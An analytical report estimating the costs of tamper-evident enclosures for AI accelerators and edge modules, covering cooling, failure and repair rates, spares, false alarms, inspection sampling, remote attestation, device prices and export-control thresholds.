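Water cooling needs much smaller openings than air cooling. According to Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs costs about $5 million and draws about 140 kilowatts. A pipe carrying about 200 litres of water a minute can remove that heat if the water warms by 10°C. With a closed loop inside the enclosure and a heat exchanger at the boundary, the pipe doesn't have to open into the interior. However, the exchanger makes the chips run a little warmer, and any pump inside is one more part technicians can't reach.

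Liquid cooling is at least familiar and reliable. Google has used it for every generation of its training chips since 2018, as *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions to a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in cooling or thermal parts caused only three of them.

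A hotter chip may also fail sooner. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* discusses a study of Titan, a supercomputer whose cold air came in at the bottom. In the lowest of its stacked cages, over 95% of GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90% in the lowest positions of that cage and above 60% in the highest. Titan's GPUs were older and did different work, so these figures are only weak evidence of how a badly cooled enclosure might affect a modern accelerator.

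Heat is easier to manage in a fanless edge module. Still air removes roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree that a surface is above the air temperature. A sealed case of 10 by 10 by 4 centimetres would therefore run about 14°C above the surrounding air with a 5-watt chip inside, and 42°C above it with a 15-watt chip. In a van at 40°C, the surface of the second case would reach 82°C, and the chip inside would be even hotter and would probably slow down. A 10% loss of speed would be twice the 5% tolerance, even before counting the price of the enclosure. Many outdoor cameras are already fanless and sealed against rain, and adding a sensing layer inside such a case should make little difference to its temperature.

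### What breaks, and how often

Published failure rates vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. The best-known figure comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 H100s. Lockwood lists 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, of which 148 came from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory. TrendForce (2024) reports a calculation that puts the annual failure rate at about 9%. But an interruption often ends with a reset, which an operator can do remotely without opening anything.

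Replacements are rarer than restarts. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand V100 GPUs, an Nvidia model from 2017. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a restart or something similar. The other eight required replacing five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU.

Two other records cover clusters of several hundred recent GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 B200s in South Korea and reports 17 failures in 55 days. Ten of them produced a GPU error code, and the listed remedy for each code was a restart or a reset. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 608 H100s over 146 days and reports eight cases in which a GPU could not swap a faulty row of memory for a spare one. Operators there replace GPUs that keep producing this error.

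The table converts these counts into yearly rates. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them from hardware. The conversion assumes eight GPUs per server.

| Record | Event counted | Yearly events per 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Lablup, 504 B200s | All failures | 22 |
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 9 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from any hardware | 8 |
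| Cui and colleagues, 608 H100s | Failed memory repairs | 3 |
| *DumpsterCluster*, 128 V100s | Replacements of any part | 6 |
| *DumpsterCluster*, 128 V100s | Replacements of GPUs | 0.8 |

A replacement rate of 5% a year is therefore a reasonable example for a GPU and the parts around it, though it may be too high for the GPU alone. Some operators have more hardware failures. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting a rate of 2–5% a month, probably for whole servers, and many of those failures needed repair by the vendor.

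These records are also a reason to leave some parts outside the enclosure. Jouppi and colleagues say the main availability problem in Google's supercomputers is the CPU host, the ordinary computer that feeds data to four TPUs. If the host sits outside the enclosure, a technician can replace it without breaking a seal. The link between the host and the accelerators then needs encryption, but Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting links of that speed would take only about 0.5% of an H100's computing power.

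### Repairs behind a sealed wall

Sealing one GPU in its own enclosure changes little about repair, because a data centre would normally swap a broken GPU for a new one anyway. Repair becomes a problem when working GPUs share the enclosure with the broken one. If each GPU has a 5% chance of failing within a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k GPUs fails is 1 − 0.95^k. That is 34% for an enclosure of eight GPUs and 97.5% for one of 72.

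If eight $30,000 GPUs share an enclosure that nobody may open, scrapping all eight at the first failure would cost an average of about $81,000 a year, compared with $12,000 for replacing only the GPUs that fail. Operators would not accept that, so a shared enclosure needs either authorised repairs or spare chips inside.

Tamper-evident enclosures allow authorised repair, since an inspector can watch the work and apply a new seal. If each opening cost $2,000 (an assumed figure), openings for eight GPUs with 0.4 failures a year between them would cost $800 a year, or $100 per GPU. Over five years that comes to $500, or 1.7% of the GPU's price, which is about a third of a 5% tolerance.

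Waiting for the authorised team would add downtime. *SIGMA* (2025), an account of a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators, reports that outside servicing schedules were already the main limit on repair time. Bringing replacement hardware into service can also cause delays. In Lablup's cluster, new hardware that training needed to restart sat unused for hours because nobody had renewed its GPU licences. A new enclosure would have new keys, which the verifier would have to register before the accelerators could return to work.

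Almost none of this applies to a $250 edge module. When it fails, the owner throws it away because a technician's time costs more than the module, so sealing it prevents almost no repairs. The same is often true of a card with several soldered chips.

### Spare chips, and the networks that can use them

Spare chips let an enclosure stay shut for longer. The table gives the number of spares a rack needs for a 95% chance of still having 72 working GPUs at the end of each period, if all GPUs, including spares, fail at 5% a year.

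| Time between openings | Spares needed | Extra GPUs to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3 | 4.2% |
| One year | 7 | 9.7% |
| Four years | 24 | 33% |

Even three spares use up most of a 5% tolerance. They add $1,250 to a $30,000 GPU, about six times the cost model's illustrative fixed cost of $200. The result depends heavily on the failure rate, though. At 1% a year, two spares would be enough for a year.

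Not all of this is an added cost, since operators keep spares anyway. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for every 60 in use, and Cui and colleagues calculate that a large system needs about 5% more GPUs than its jobs use. But a spare sealed into one rack can replace only servers in that rack, while a spare outside the enclosure can replace any broken server in the cluster.

Longer testing before sealing would help, because a few bad units cause much of the trouble. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for over half of the times a server was left out of a training job. When Cui and colleagues removed the worst GPUs from their calculation, the average time between errors on a server rose from 67 to 190 hours.

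Spares work best in a rack where every GPU connects to central switches, as in Nvidia's NVL72. The switches can send a broken GPU's traffic to a spare anywhere in the rack. In Google's TPU systems, each chip also passes on its neighbours' data, so a distant spare can't take a broken chip's place in the grid. *Morphlux* (2025) gives an example in which two chips fail in a group of 32 and the whole job has to move to 32 other chips.

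Google deals with this by keeping spares at a larger scale. Its Ironwood supercomputer has 144 cubes of 64 chips, and optical switches can connect any cube to any other. A single chip fault marks a whole cube as unhealthy (Vasudev and Pichika, 2026, *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*). Google expects 130 of the 144 cubes to be fully healthy 95% of the time, and customers can use the good chips in the other cubes for smaller jobs. An enclosure around each cube would fit this arrangement fairly well, because the supercomputer can run without a cube that is waiting for an authorised repair.

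New designs might put spares inside the grid. *LUMION* (2025) proposes optical connections that can swap in single chips, and calculates that four spares in a 64-chip rack would meet a 95% availability target. *UB-Mesh* (2025) describes a rack whose 64 accelerators form a mesh, with backup accelerators attached through switches. Both must be designed into the rack, so neither helps existing hardware.

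Software can also reduce the need for spare GPUs. Large models often run on groups of GPUs that work in lockstep, so one failure can idle the whole group. In a simulation in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025), a cluster working in groups of 64 had 6% of its GPUs unavailable when only 0.1% had failed. Keeping a job at full size would have taken 7.6% more GPUs. The paper's method lets a group continue with, for example, 62 GPUs instead of 64. A sealed rack could then have no spares and run on fewer GPUs as some failed, though if 5% failed each year, its capacity would average almost 10% below full over four years.

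All of these methods depend on mature hardware. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* reported in mid-2025 that nobody had yet completed a large training run on Nvidia's first 72-GPU racks, partly because of reliability problems. Sealing a new product in its first months would be a bad idea if engineers still had to open it regularly.

### False alarms

Petrie and Aarne list a low false-alarm rate among their design goals but give no figure, and nobody appears to have published a measured rate for an enclosure around AI hardware. How low the rate needs to be depends on what happens when an alarm goes off.

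A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,390 racks of 72. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of this size has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. If each rack had one false alarm a year that only paused it, the cluster would have about four more interruptions a day, an increase of 5%. That would be a nuisance, especially if each rack had to wait for an inspector. If the alarms burned out the chips instead, they would destroy as many chips each year as the cluster contains.

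To keep losses from destructive false alarms below 0.5% of the hardware's price over five years, no more than one enclosure in 1,000 could have such an alarm each year. To be 95% confident of that rate in advance, a maker would need about 3,000 enclosure-years of operation without a false alarm. Running 3,000 enclosures for a year would put $750,000 of hardware at risk with $250 edge modules, and $15 billion with $5 million racks. The maker could replace the GPUs with heaters, as in security tests, but would still need 3,000 racks and roughly their normal power supply.

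Spares, lost speed and destructive false alarms cost more when the enclosed hardware is more valuable, and using cheaper enclosure parts does not reduce these costs. The term r in the cost formula therefore matters most for flagship accelerators.

### Sending someone to look

A tamper-evident enclosure deters nobody unless someone checks it, but inspectors need not check every device. If a fraction p of devices show signs of tampering, and inspectors choose n at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

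P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of devices have been altered and inspectors check 300, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device. This assumes that they notice every altered device they examine, which past tests on seals make doubtful. If they notice only half, the chance falls to 78%, and they need about 600 checks to get back to 95%.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet. To detect tampering with 1% of the units, 300 checks are enough for either 10,000 accelerators or five million edge modules. The cost of each check, however, differs greatly between the two. There seem to be no published figures for such visits, so the assumption here is that an inspector costs $1,000 a day including travel, and can examine 50 enclosures a day in one data centre or visit four scattered sites.

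| | Flagship in a data centre | Edge module in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $30,000 | $250 |
| One check | $20 | $250 |
| A sample of 300 | $6,000 | $75,000 |
| Checking every device once a year | 0.07% of the price | 100% of the price |

Checking every module would obviously be absurd. A sample of 300 is still cheap, at 1.5 cents per module when spread over five million.

Sampling edge modules gives inspectors some information about the whole fleet but almost none about any one owner. If a company altered 1% of the accelerators in a large data centre, 300 checks there would have a 95% chance of discovering it. If a shopkeeper altered all ten of his modules, 300 checks among five million modules would have a 0.06% chance of catching him. Catching him reliably would require checking a large share of all modules. Sampling therefore works against a single organisation that alters modules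 on a large scale, but doesn't deter thousands of small owners acting separately.

Data centres also allow more thorough checks, and MIRI describes several levels. At the lightest, an inspector might switch on a radio jammer inside an enclosure and measure how much of the signal leaks out, or check electronics set in clear resin by comparing the pattern of reflective particles in the resin with the one on record. MIRI thinks inspectors could check most of a data centre's groups of racks this way. Opening a server reveals more but takes it out of service. X-rays can show whether the inside of a component matches its design, and inspectors could take a few parts away and dismantle them completely.

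The lost working time need not cost much. A $30,000 GPU that lasts five years costs about $16 a day, so idling 300 of them for a day wastes roughly $5,000. If each of the 300 checks stopped a whole rack of 72 GPUs, the loss would be about $355,000. Inspectors could reduce that by checking racks that were already open for repair, but if they checked only those racks, the owner would know which ones to leave unaltered.

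### Checking from a distance

Remote attestation, in which a device proves its condition with a signed message, could replace many of these visits. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signed "all OK" signal, and that somebody investigate any accelerator that fails to send it. If the signing key comes from a PUF in the enclosure wall, drilling through the wall destroys the key and the signals stop. A chip behind an ordinary seal could keep signing messages after someone cut the seal, as long as its key survived.

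Even a PUF is vulnerable when the device reads out the key to use it. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker might capture the key at that moment by probing the chip's wiring, unless the enclosure wall is built so that nobody can reach the wiring without destroying the PUF. Occasional physical checks would therefore still be worthwhile.

Silence from a device is harder to interpret than a signal, because someone might have opened the device, or it might have broken, lost its connection or run out of power. A data centre can usually find out quickly, because a diagnostic tool can identify the server and a technician can then go and look at it. Salpekar and colleagues tested Meta's diagnostic tool on about 1,500 failures they caused deliberately, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

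Edge modules usually run with nobody nearby. If 5% of five million modules failed each year, 250,000 would stop responding, not counting those with a bad connection. At $250 a visit, investigating them all would cost $62.5 million a year, which is $12.50 for every module in the fleet, or 5% of its price. Having owners mail unresponsive modules to a laboratory for $20 each would reduce this to $1 per module in the fleet. An owner who had altered a module would probably report it stolen instead of mailing it, so regulators would also need to limit how many modules an owner could lose before an inspector visited.

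## Enclosure cost set against device prices and computing power

If a rule let an enclosure add 5% to the price of regulated hardware, the maker could spend $2,000 to protect a $40,000 accelerator and $12.50 to protect a $250 edge module. Both budgets depend on the device's price, and prices of cheap AI hardware rose sharply in 2026.

### Prices in late 2026

Notebookcheck reports that Nvidia raised prices across its Jetson range of edge modules and kits without explanation. The entry-level Orin Nano Super kit went from $249 to $399 and the T5000 module from $2,999 to $4,999. The old Jetson Nano module rose from $99 to $199, although the product hadn't changed.

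Gaming graphics cards have also become more expensive. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that prices rose 35% in three months. Nvidia's RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 in early 2025, and buyers now pay two and a half times that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, points to the rising cost of video memory and a lack of sale discounts.

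Most flagship accelerators have no list price, so analysts have to estimate what buyers pay. Nvidia has started shipping its Rubin chips, but according to Epoch AI, it had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, so the best price evidence is still for the previous generation, Blackwell.

One H100-equivalent is the H100's speed on dense 8-bit operations, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts at 1,979 trillion per second. Makers of cheaper devices tend to advertise figures calculated on a more favorable basis. Nvidia gives the T5000 2,070 trillion operations per second, but that figure is for 4-bit operations with sparsity, a technique that skips some multiplications by zero. Halving it once for the 4-bit operations and again for sparsity leaves about 520 trillion, or 0.26 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's figure of 67 trillion for the Orin Nano Super is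 for 8-bit operations and also appears to assume sparsity, so it needs only one halving.

| Class | Device | Price | Basis of price | Power (watts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | Estimated | 1,400 | 2.5 |
| Flagship | Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | Estimated | 1,200 | 2.5 |
| Flagship | AMD MI355X | $27,500 | Estimated | 1,400 | 2.5 |
| Flagship rack | Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | About $4 million | Reported | About 140,000 | 182 |
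| Custom data-centre chip | Google TPU v7 | $11,700 | Estimated cost to Google | 960 | 2.3 |
| Custom data-centre chip | Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | Estimated cost to Google | 380 | 0.93 |
| Custom data-centre chip | Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | Estimated cost to Amazon | 500 | 0.67 |
| Inference card | Nvidia L40S | About $7,500 | Rough, before the 2026 rises | 350 | 0.37 |
| Inference card | Nvidia L4 | About $2,500 | Rough, before the 2026 rises | 72 | 0.12 |
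| Consumer card | Nvidia RTX 5090 | $5,000 | Observed minimum | 575 | 0.42 |
| Edge module | Nvidia Jetson T5000 | $4,999 | Listed, for 1,000 or more | 130 | 0.26 |
| Edge module | Nvidia Jetson T4000 | $2,999 | Listed, for 1,000 or more | 70 | 0.15 |
| Edge kit | Nvidia Orin Nano Super | $399 | Listed | 25 | 0.017 |
| Many-chip board | Tenstorrent n300 (two chips) | $1,399 | Launch price, 2024 | 300 | 0.24 |

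The figures for flagship and custom chips come from Epoch AI's sales data. The rack price is at the upper end of the $3.7 million to $4 million that Apple reportedly paid, though one bank's analysts estimated it at $3 million. The custom chips don't fit the usual classes because they cost no more than inference cards, yet Google and AI developers such as Anthropic use them for frontier work.

### Selling price or manufacturing cost

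The gap between what a flagship costs to make and what it sells for is very large. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks the cost down roughly as follows:

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Chips lost when packaging fails | $1,000 |
| Logic dies, which do the computing | $900 |
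| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | About $500 (the remainder) |

The least certain item is the loss from failed packaging, which could be from $420 to $1,700. A failed package destroys the logic and memory inside it, which are worth $3,800 together. If 80% of packages succeed, the waste per good unit is $3,800 × (1/0.8 − 1) = $950, close to the central estimate. Epoch AI's total covers only the module, not research, software, servers or networking.

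A $200 enclosure would add 3.1% to the B200's manufacturing cost but 0.5% to its $37,000 price. A $1,000 enclosure would add 16% and 2.7%. With a tolerance of 5%, the $1,000 enclosure is therefore acceptable relative to price but far above the limit relative to manufacturing cost.

Selling price is the better basis for a mandate, because the tolerances describe how much extra buyers would accept. But the enclosure's cost must then also be what the buyer pays for it, which may be well above the cost of the parts. At the reported prices, Nvidia keeps about 80% of a B200's price after manufacturing costs. If it wanted the same margin on the enclosure, $200 of parts would raise the price by $1,000. Nvidia might absorb some of that increase, since it would still make a large profit on each chip. A maker of cheap modules with a thin margin could absorb less.

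Manufacturing cost is also an unstable basis for comparison because component costs change. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the B200's memory became 50% more expensive, a $200 enclosure would fall from 3.1% of the manufacturing cost to about 2.5% or less.

Selling prices have the same problem. A $20 enclosure was 20% of the Jetson Nano's price before Nvidia doubled it, and is now 10%. A $200 enclosure for an RTX 5090 was 10% of the card's price at launch and is now 4%, which would bring it within a 5% tolerance. Yet buyers are no more able to pay for security than before, and are probably less willing after paying so much for the card.

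Google and Amazon buy chips of their own design from suppliers and have mostly used them in-house or rented them out, so a rule based on selling price would need a substitute for the price of these chips. Epoch AI reports that Google and its main TPU supplier, Broadcom, have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers, which should eventually reveal a market price.

### The enclosure share at $20, $200 and $1,000

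Three assumed enclosure costs, $20, $200 and $1,000, span most of the evidence so far. The $20 figure is a guess at the cost of the live tamper protection in a shop's card reader. The $200 figure is the cost model's example, and is towards the top of the $61–260 per GPU that MIRI's shielding parts would cost in a guarded site. The $1,000 figure is a little above the $816 per GPU that the same shielding would cost with expensive optical equipment.

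The table gives the enclosure's cost as a share of each device's price, excluding any losses from false alarms or slower operation. The last column shows the most that could be spent on an enclosure under the 5% tolerance that Petrie and Aarne suggest for regulated hardware.

| Device | $20 enclosure | $200 enclosure | $1,000 enclosure | 5% of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU in an NVL72 rack ($55,600 with its share of the rack) | 0.04% | 0.4% | 1.8% | $2,780 |
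| B300 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.3% | $2,150 |
| B200 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.7% | $1,850 |
| MI355X | 0.07% | 0.7% | 3.6% | $1,375 |
| TPU v7 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 8.5% | $587 |
| L40S | 0.3% | 2.7% | 13% | $375 |
| RTX 5090 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 20% | $250 |
| Jetson T5000 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 20% | $250 |
| TPU v6e | 0.5% | 4.9% | 25% | $203 |
| Jetson T4000 | 0.7% | 6.7% | 33% | $150 |
| L4 | 0.8% | 8.0% | 40% | $125 |
| Tenstorrent n300 | 1.4% | 14% | 71% | $70 |
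| Orin Nano Super | 5.0% | 50% | 251% | $19.95 |

A $1,000 enclosure costs less than 5% of the price of every flagship, and a $20 one costs less than 2% of the price of every device except the Orin Nano. At $200, the middle column, devices in the same class get different results. The L40S qualifies and the L4 doesn't, though both are inference cards, and the T5000 and T4000 edge modules also fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. A device's class is therefore a poor guide to whether a mandate could cover it affordably.

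The Orin Nano kit's budget is almost exactly the assumed cost of protecting a card reader, though a 0.5% allowance for false alarms would cut the budget to about $18. At the kit's old price, the budget would have been $12.45, which covers the $8 of parts in one of Johnston's unfinished electronic seals but leaves little for fitting and testing. The kit includes a board that a finished robot or camera might not use, and a maker who bought only the module would pay less and have a smaller budget.

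A budget of $2,000 per flagship GPU gives engineers many more options. It could pay for MIRI's more expensive shielding and leave over $1,000 per GPU for seals, inspection and repairs, though buying spare chips could quickly use up the remainder.

### Enclosure dollars per H100-equivalent

Dividing the same three costs by each device's performance shows what it would cost to protect a given amount of computing power.

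| Device | Price per H100-equivalent | $20 enclosure | $200 enclosure | $1,000 enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $17,000 | $8 | $79 | $396 |
| MI355X | $10,800 | $8 | $79 | $393 |
| TPU v7 | $5,000 | $9 | $86 | $429 |
| TPU v6e | $4,400 | $22 | $216 | $1,080 |
| RTX 5090 | $11,800 | $47 | $472 | $2,360 |
| L40S | $20,200 | $54 | $540 | $2,700 |
| Jetson T5000 | $19,100 | $76 | $765 | $3,820 |
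| Tenstorrent n300 | $5,900 | $85 | $849 | $4,250 |
| Jetson T4000 | $19,800 | $132 | $1,320 | $6,600 |
| L4 | $20,400 | $164 | $1,640 | $8,180 |
| Orin Nano Super | $23,600 | $1,180 | $11,800 | $59,100 |

Every Nvidia product in the table except the gaming card, from the $43,000 flagship to the $399 kit, is priced at $17,000 to $24,000 per H100-equivalent. Enclosure share and enclosure cost per H100-equivalent therefore rank these products in nearly the same order. Google's chips are again an exception. A TPU v6e has a larger enclosure share than an L40S at every assumed cost, but protecting the same amount of computing power costs 60% less with the TPU.

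Matching the peak operations of one B300 takes 149 Orin Nano kits. Even if each kit needed only a $20 enclosure and the B300 needed a $1,000 one, enclosing the kits would cost $2,980, about three times as much. To protect the same computing power for the same total cost, each kit's enclosure would have to cost about 1/150 as much as the B300's.

Someone who wanted computing power without enclosures would save no money by buying edge modules, which cost at least as much per H100-equivalent as a B300. The RTX 5090 is about 30% cheaper on paper, but it lacks the fast links that large training runs need. A $1,000 enclosure adds only $396 to the $17,000 that an H100-equivalent costs on a B300, so its cost would give an honest buyer little reason to choose other hardware. A buyer who wanted to avoid monitoring might still do so.

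Enclosure cost per unit of computing power should fall as devices improve. Nvidia (2026) says the Jetson Orin Nano 2, announced in August, has twice the inference performance of its predecessor in the same form factor. If its peak operations have also doubled, a given enclosure would cost half as much per H100-equivalent. Connect Tech, which sells hardware for Jetson modules, says the T3000 has similar inference performance to the T5000 at roughly half the size and power, which would also make the enclosure easier to cool.

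### One enclosure per chip or one per board

Tenstorrent, a start-up that makes many-chip boards, is a useful example because it has published prices. Its n300 card has two Wormhole chips and launched at about $700 per chip. Its Galaxy server has 32 Wormhole chips in a four-by-eight grid, which would cost about $22,400 at the same price per chip. A complete server costs more because of its other parts, so the enclosure-cost shares below are on the high side.

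The cost model's example has $150 of parts that chips can share and $50 of parts for each chip:

| Boundary | Enclosures | Cost of each | Total | Enclosure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip | 32 | $200 | $6,400 | 29% |
| Each two-chip card | 16 | $250 | $4,000 | 18% |
| The whole tray of 32 | 1 | $1,750 | $1,750 | 7.8% |

The connections make the difference larger. A grid of four by eight has 28 links along its rows and 24 along its columns. With one enclosure per chip, all 52 links run outside the walls and need encryption at both ends. With one enclosure around the tray, they stay inside, and only the links to the outside world need it. Wormhole chips may lose more or less speed to encryption than an H100, but borrowing Petrie and Aarne's H100 figures (3% for the fast links, 0.5% for the network connection) and adding 0.5% for false alarms gives:

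| Boundary | Chip at $700 | Chip at $1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip | 32% | 18% |
| The whole tray | 8.8% | 4.9% |

Doubling the chip price lowers the tray's enclosure cost to just under 5% of the device price, but the share for separately enclosed chips stays far higher. To match the tray's original 8.8%, a chip with its own enclosure would have to cost about $3,800, more than five times as much as it does. Whether the enclosure surrounds the whole tray or each chip therefore matters more here than any plausible change in the chip price.

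The tray also has drawbacks. Its 32 chips draw almost 5 kilowatts, so the enclosure needs a substantial cooling system, which the $50 per chip may not cover. A breach would also give an attacker all 32 chips, whose computing power is worth about $98,000 at the earlier figure of $26,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $3,100 for a single chip. A stronger wall would reduce the saving, but it would have to cost $4,650 more to cancel the saving on parts alone, and the tray's internal links would still not need encryption.

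Counting chips is also ambiguous for flagships. Each Blackwell GPU contains two dies in one package. According to Epoch AI, Jensen Huang was counting dies when he said that Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs, which is why other counts are three million. Nobody would build a separate housing for each die, but under a rule that priced enclosures "per chip", a B200's share could differ by a factor of two depending on whether dies or packages were counted.

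### Where the computing power is

The cutoff matters less if little computing power lies below it. Epoch AI's quarterly data from January 2026 covers chips sold from 2022 until late 2025. It needs one large correction, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* cut the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March. With that change, the sales add up to about 17.3 million H100-equivalents:

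| Price of the chip | H100-equivalents | Share of total | Largest contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 or more | 11.5 million | 66% | H100 and H200, B200, B300 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 1.7 million | 10% | MI300X, A100, H20 |
| Under $10,000 | 4.0 million | 23% | TPU v6e, Trainium2, TPU v5e |
| No price estimate | 0.2 million | 1% | Amazon's Trainium1 and Inferentia |

The total is below the 20 million in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), partly because the January data left out most of the last quarter of 2025. About 16 million of the 20 million were probably running by the end of that year, since new chips take time to install. The same article estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of what was running worldwide. A mandate for all flagships would therefore also impose costs on many owners not involved in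 frontier AI, such as companies that run recommendation systems.

Nearly all the computing power in chips under $10,000 belongs to Google and Amazon. It sits in data centres, which makes it much easier to enclose and inspect than its price suggests. If every chip had its own enclosure, though, price would exclude much of it. The next table applies a 5% tolerance, with 0.5% set aside for false alarms:

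| Fixed cost of each enclosure | Lowest qualifying price | Computing power in chips that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $444 | 99% |
| $200 | $4,444 | 78% |
| $1,000 | $22,222 | 63% |
| $2,000 | $44,444 | None |

The fall from 63% to nothing is abrupt because the main Nvidia chips have similar prices. Epoch AI uses a price of $25,000 for H100s and H200s, so they drop out when the enclosure costs more than $1,125. The B200 drops out at $1,665 and the B300 at $1,935. If the enclosure were measured against the price of the whole rack, the fall would come at a slightly higher cost, about $2,500 per GPU.

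Sharing enclosures has a larger effect for cheaper chips. If four chips shared each enclosure, the lowest qualifying price in the $200 example would fall to about $1,900, so every chip with a price estimate would qualify, including all of Google's.

Cheap, weaker chips may have become less important in data centres since then, even as Google's share has grown. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That averages 2.5 H100s per TPU, so most of them are probably in the same performance class as the TPU v7, which costs Google more than $10,000 per chip.

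These totals leave out most of the hardware at the bottom of the price range. Epoch AI does not count gaming cards or chips for self-driving cars, and it rounds sales of Nvidia's L40 inference card down to zero because it lacks information. Leaving out the L40 probably makes little difference. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. At $7,500 a card, that would be at most 400,000 cards, with about 0.4% of the computing power of the 17.3 million H100-equivalents.

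Gaming cards are a much larger gap. People buy perhaps 35 million desktop graphics cards a year. If the average card provides 0.06 H100-equivalents, about as much as Nvidia's RTX 4060, that adds roughly 2 million H100-equivalents a year, a tenth of the computing power of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Putting a $200 enclosure on each card would cost $7 billion a year, while protecting the same amount of computing power in B300s would cost about $170 million. Gaming cards add up to a lot of computing power to leave uncovered, but it is spread over millions of homes and connected by home internet lines.

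There seem to be no good public figures for the total computing power of edge modules. Five million modules as powerful as the Orin Nano Super would provide about 85,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.5% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. At $20 each, their enclosures would cost $100 million. Far more powerful modules exist, and cars and robots may use them in large numbers, so the true computing power could be much higher.

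### If the assumed cost is wrong by a factor of ten

All these results rest on guesses about the enclosure's cost. An enclosure guessed to cost $200 could plausibly cost $20 or $2,000, and at those costs some of the conclusions would change completely.

Whether inference cards and the more expensive edge modules qualify at 5% depends almost entirely on the guessed enclosure cost. All of them pass at $20 and none passes at $2,000. Flagships pass comfortably at $20 and $200, and still pass at $1,000. At $2,000, a B300 misses by a fraction of a percentage point once false alarms are counted, and an MI355X misses by more than two points. Even flagships might not qualify after a tenfold overrun, unless they shared enclosures or the rule used the price of the whole server.

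The cheapest edge hardware fails at enclosure costs of both $2,000 and $200, and the Orin Nano kit still fails narrowly at $20. The conclusion for that kit therefore holds if the $200 guess is ten times too high, but not if the $20 guess is. A $2 enclosure would be about 0.5% of the kit's price, though $2 is closer to the cost of a simple seal or a secure key-storage chip than of a complete enclosure.

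Errors that change every enclosure's cost by the same factor do not affect the comparisons between devices. The Orin Nano would still cost 149 times as much to protect per H100-equivalent as a B300, and would cost 15 times as much even if its enclosure were ten times cheaper than the B300's. The tray of 32 chips would still cost 3.7 times less to enclose than 32 separately protected chips, provided the estimates for the shared parts and the parts for each chip were wrong by the same factor. Two-thirds of the computing power in Epoch AI's data would still be in chips that cost at least $20,000, because that share depends only on chip prices and sales.

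## Which hardware rules have covered and could cover

No government seems to require tamper-evident enclosures on AI accelerators yet, so the closest evidence of which hardware such a rule would cover comes from other rules on AI chips. Lawmakers mostly choose hardware for those rules by performance, intended use and total computing power, and hardly consider price. If they chose by cost, the rules would cover only devices that are cheap to protect relative to their price.

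### Export controls

US export controls rank chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, not counting speedups from sparsity, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and it lets regulators catch small, fast chips that a buyer could combine.

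Since October 2023 the controls have started at a TPP of 4,800, with lower limits for denser chips. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), proposed by the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would write similar limits into the annual defence bill. It would cover chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. It would also cover chips with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, and exempt anything that its maker does not design or market for data centres.

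The table applies these limits to devices from the price comparison. The TPP figures are calculated, and the last column leaves out false alarms and lost speed.

| Device | Price | TPP | Under Mast's limits | Share of a $200 enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 40,000 | Covered | 0.5% |
| Nvidia H20 | $12,200 (2024) | 2,370 | Covered for its memory speed | 1.6% |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | $5,000 | 6,700 | Exempt, as a gaming card | 4.0% |
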